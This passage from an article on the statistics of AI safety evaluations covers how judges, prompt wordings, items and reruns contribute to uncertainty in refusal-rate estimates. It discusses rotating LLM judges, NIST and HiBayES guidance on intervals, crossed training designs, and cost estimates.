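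Using four times as many items barely helps, because 45 of the original variance of 50.2 comes from relying on one wording and one judge. Using four judges reduces the judge component from 36 to 9. However, the best choice depends on the size of each component. If the judge component were 1 instead of 36, four wordings would give a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for four times as many items and 3.5 for four judges.

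An evaluator therefore needs a pilot study to estimate the components. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to vary in use, and reports that one pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times larger. A pilot with three judges gives only a rough estimate of how much judges differ in general, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with larger and smaller values for the judge component.

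For a comparison of two models on the same items, wordings and judges, the terms for I, W and J cancel. The interactions with the target model (TI, TW and TJ) take their place. Anand uses the resulting relative error to calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is roughly the smallest gap between two models that would be statistically significant:

1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

In the example of ten models and four judges, relative error was 20 with one judge and 5 with four. The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 12 points with one judge and 6 with four.

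### Three judges, three wordings and 141 answers

Messing used the components from AILuminate, where judges accounted for most of the uncertainty, to predict the standard error of 360 designs. The simplest had one judge label all 141 answers once under one set of instructions. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% and required nine times as many labels. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight reruns, cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many labels as the simplest.

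The full design adds so little because it has the same three judges and 141 answers, and extra wordings and reruns cannot reduce the error from either. On the same budget as the simplest design, replacing some items with more judges reduced the standard error by 9%. That gain is modest partly because each judge must label every answer, so adding judges means testing fewer items.

Adding judges is not always the best use of an evaluation budget. MMLU has an answer key, and questions contributed 80% of the variance in its average. The plan from Messing's D study therefore added new questions until it had used all 200, and only then added wordings. A plan that used a single wording stopped improving once it ran out of questions, and at larger budgets it had about twice the error of the D-study plan. Repeating every question three times was the worst plan, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the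 D-study plan.

The simulated ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* show a similar pattern. Five reruns raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, four prompts with one judge raised it to 0.84, and two prompts with two judges raised it to 0.88. The last two designs use the same number of ratings.

### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, a rate called its coverage. An ordinary interval for an average uses only the spread of the labels and the number of items. When one judge labels everything, that judge's strictness shifts every label equally without adding to the spread, so the interval doesn't account for it.

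Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges scored each comparison under five wordings. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value, while the ordinary interval used only one combination. The interval's coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because more data made the interval narrower without moving its center closer to that average.

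The same calculation for the invented refusal test gives lower coverage. With one judge, the ordinary interval would cover the true rate about 47% of the time with 300 items and 26% with 1,200. Coverage is low because the components for judges and wordings are large compared with the remaining error.

Messing's wider interval adds the variance from judges and wordings, and its coverage stayed at or above 95%. It is too conservative when the evaluator needs results only for a fixed panel of judges. In simulations of this case, it covered the true value 99% to 100% of the time. An evaluator who will always use the same panel and wordings should hold them fixed and resample only the items.

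For rankings, one judge also limits how reliable the results can become. Adding items does not shrink the interaction between target model and judge, so as their number grows the generalizability coefficient approaches

σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(TJ)]

Anand estimated this ceiling for four sets of questions that judges scored from 0 to 5. One panel had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. The other had only the six current models. The last column shows how many judges from the second panel an evaluator would need to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a common threshold, with 30 items and three reruns.

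| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Questions chosen to separate models | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

MT-Bench's ceiling with six judges is 0.798 before rounding, so one judge could not reach 0.8 however many questions the evaluator added. On the other three sets, one current judge could reach 0.8. Ranking therefore doesn't always require a second judge, and whether it does depends on which judges the evaluator would accept.

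Better scoring instructions can raise the ceiling at no extra cost per label. Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions. On matched data, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, although this test included only 11 systems. Judges favored whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points, so an evaluator would have to present each pair in both orders.

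These tests measured general answer quality, and judges may disagree in other ways about safety. Comparing two answers also can't show whether either model meets a fixed safety standard. Similarly, if questions are chosen because they separate models, the refusal rate on them doesn't describe performance on ordinary requests.

### Rotating the judges

Several judges need not mean several labels per answer. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues propose giving each answer to one judge and rotating the judges across the test. Their equation for a given target model is

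score = panel average + item + answer + judge offset + residual

A judge's offset for a model is the judge's average score for that model minus the panel's average score for it, so the panel's offsets add up to zero. Suppose the offsets of a three-judge panel are +6, +1 and −7 points. If each judge labels 100 of 300 answers, the offsets cancel in the average, and the evaluation needs only 300 labels.

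Rotation also helps when comparing models, because it replaces one judge's favoritism with the panel's average view of each model. Using the same judge for both models already cancels its general strictness but not its favoritism toward one of them, since each model has its own set of offsets. On MT-Bench, for example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored Qwen 2.5 7B more than one point below the panel average.

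Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using the same number of labels. In the formulas, n is the number of items, B is the number of labels per item and K is the number of judges. G stands for differences between answers to the same item, J for judge offsets and R for the residual. The formulas leave out the item term, which is the same in all four. The third column gives their values for GPT-5.2's scores on MT-Bench, with 80 questions and five labels per question. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice.

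| Method | Variance | GPT-5.2 | Different top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge labels everything | σ²(J) + [σ²(G) + σ²(R)]/(nB) | 0.34 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | [σ²(G) + σ²(J) + σ²(R)]/(nB) | 0.0024 | 33% |
| All judges label each answer | [Kσ²(G) + σ²(R)]/(nB) | 0.0024 | 27% |
| Rotation | [σ²(G) + σ²(R)]/(nB) | 0.0016 | 20% |

Having all judges label each answer cancels their offsets but leaves only a fifth as many answers. Random assignment keeps all the answers, but by chance some judges label more than others. Rotation avoids both problems. If each item gets only one label, the evaluator shuffles the items and rotates the judges from one item to the next. Without shuffling, one judge might get most of the questions on a particular subject.

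Zhu and colleagues tested five models and used the same five as judges. Every judge scored every answer, and the researchers then drew 5,000 smaller samples for each method. With 50 labels per question, rotating the judges picked a different top model 0.2% of the time, while using a single judge still did so about half the time.

In a repeat of the test on MindEval, which simulates 50 therapy sessions of ten turns each, a single judge picked a different top model 20% of the time. Rotating judges, assigning them at random and using all of them never did, so the main benefit there came from having several judges rather than from their order.

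In the invented refusal test, rotating four judges and four wordings over 1,200 items gives a standard error of 3.5 points, the lowest of any design considered here with 1,200 labels. Differences between judges still account for 9 of the remaining variance of 12.5, because the four judges represent a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about these four, those differences no longer add to the variance, and the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

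The panel average can still be wrong, because rotation keeps any bias the judges share and gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. Qwen 2.5 7B labeled a fifth of the answers, although its ranking of the five models on MT-Bench had a correlation of only 0.30 with the panel's. Rotation also leaves most answers with one label, so the evaluator can't see which of them the judges would disagree about. To find disagreements and correct for shared errors, an evaluator can have all the judges and several people label a random subset of the answers.

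### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

In the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers all the questions the test represents.

The same distinction applies to refusal rates. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, with an item component of 225 and a rerun component of 250. It leaves out wordings and judges.

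| Reruns per request | Standard error, these 1,000 requests | Standard error, all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 points | 0.69 points |
| 10 | 0.16 points | 0.50 points |

Rerunning the same 1,000 requests greatly improves the estimate for those requests but helps less with the wider set, because it adds no new requests. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of requests, gives 0.69 with one rerun. NIST explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set) but too large for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the 1,000 requests).

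Keller and colleagues recommend considering a mixed-effects model for generalized accuracy. In their tests, it gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions about the data, which evaluators should disclose and check. It also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can help evaluators find faulty ones.

Most safety claims concern requests that users might make in future, so they need the wider interval. Even that interval covers only requests similar to those in the test, so it would not account for a new kind of jailbreak. The three benchmarks in the NIST report measure accuracy, so a safety evaluator who uses judges needs to add terms for the judges.

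A test often has many more questions in one category than in another, which gives the larger category more influence on the pooled score. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute address this problem in HiBayES, their software for Bayesian mixed models. In their example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, while their hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two categories. Neither weighting is right for every purpose, so an evaluator should decide how much each kind of harm matters before calculating an overall refusal rate.

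The results also support reporting a range of plausible values when a decision depends on a threshold. If a model refuses 80% of requests in the invented test and the rule requires 75%, the probability that it truly meets the rule is about 77% with one judge and 1,200 items, and about 92% with four rotating judges and wordings. Ignoring the uncertainty from judges and wordings would make compliance look almost certain in both cases. These probabilities assume normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any rate.

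Two recommendations from Luettgau and colleagues need care in safety testing. Partial pooling steadies estimates for small categories by moving them toward the average, but it could also make a model look safer in a category where it is unusually weak. They also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. A model tested on very few items has a wide interval, which could contain another model's interval even if the two behave differently. A better test is to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether every value in it is too small to matter.

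### Crossing all four sources

Separating the effects of the base model, post-training, wording and judge in one study requires a crossed design with repeated training. A version with small models could use:

- five data recipes with three pretraining runs each, for 15 base models
- four post-training methods with two seeds each, for 120 target models
- 500 requests under four wordings with five reruns, for 10,000 answers per target model
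- four judges that label every answer

The four post-training methods could combine each of two safety datasets with each of two kinds of preference optimization, so that the study could separate the effect of the dataset from that of the optimization. The design has 1,920 combinations of target model, wording and judge, and produces 1.2 million answers and 4.8 million labels.

The 120 target models provide 119 degrees of freedom for separating the training sources.

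| Source | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Data recipe | 4 |
| Pretraining run within recipe | 10 |
| Post-training method | 3 |
| Data recipe × method | 12 |
| Pretraining run × method | 30 |
| Post-training seed | 60 |

The study would measure seed variation fairly precisely, but five recipes and four judges would still give wide intervals for how much recipes and judges vary in general. It would make sense to treat the post-training methods as fixed and limit the conclusions to those four.

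Chang and colleagues report that, for models with 1 billion parameters, generating and judging about 124,500 answers took 1.87 GPU-hours per model. The last row of the table gives a rough estimate that scales this figure to 10,000 answers and allows four times as long for the four judges, assuming that they are small open models.

| Step | Number | GPU-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 | 745 | 11,200 |
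| Post-training | 120 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Answers and labels | 120 | 0.6 | 70 |

Pretraining accounts for about three quarters of the nearly 15,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could skip it by using the public DataDecide base models, as Chang and colleagues did. The rest of the work would take 3,700 GPU-hours, less than the roughly 5,000 they used for their main set of models. Larger models would need far more compute. At the earlier figure of about 15,000 GPU-hours per 7-billion-parameter run, 15 pretraining runs would take 225,000 hours on an older type of GPU.

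No published study appears to have crossed all four sources with repeated training seeds. Chang and colleagues came closest with their 150 models, but they varied the post-training data only in a smaller experiment and did not test each request with neutral rewordings.

Other studies each cover part of the design. The cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues measured cognitive biases rather than safety. Gringras collected 60,112 safety outcomes, but only from finished models, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Messing varied the judges and their instructions but not the models' training.

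### What developers and outside evaluators can vary

| Source | Developer | Outsider with model weights | Outsider with access only through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | Yes, at high cost | Mainly through public collections of runs | No |
| Post-training method and seed | Yes | Yes, if the base model is public | No, apart from any further fine-tuning the service allows |
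| Items, wordings and reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the service's limits |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used its access as a developer to isolate the effect of safety training. It trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training, but aimed the safety training of one at refusal and the other at giving safe answers. Any difference between them therefore comes from the safety training or from chance. The paper also compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which received the two kinds of safety training but also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, but outsiders could test only the released pair, which could not by itself have shown that safety training was responsible.

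A developer that can't afford a second pretraining run can still repeat post-training with several seeds. It can also test the model after each training stage and give outside evaluators access to those versions.

Outsiders can still test a model in the form people will use. In Gringras's study, placing one model inside a scaffold changed its measured safety on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 percentage points. An evaluator who tests the model only with direct questions could miss a change of that size.

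Developers can also try many versions of a model or test and publish only the best result. Messing simulated a developer who submits 27 versions to Chatbot Arena and reports the highest score. With one judge and one wording, this raised the expected score by 56 points on the site's Elo rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the gain to 32 points. An outside evaluator can limit such selection further by choosing the items, wordings and judges before seeing any results, and by reporting every version tested.
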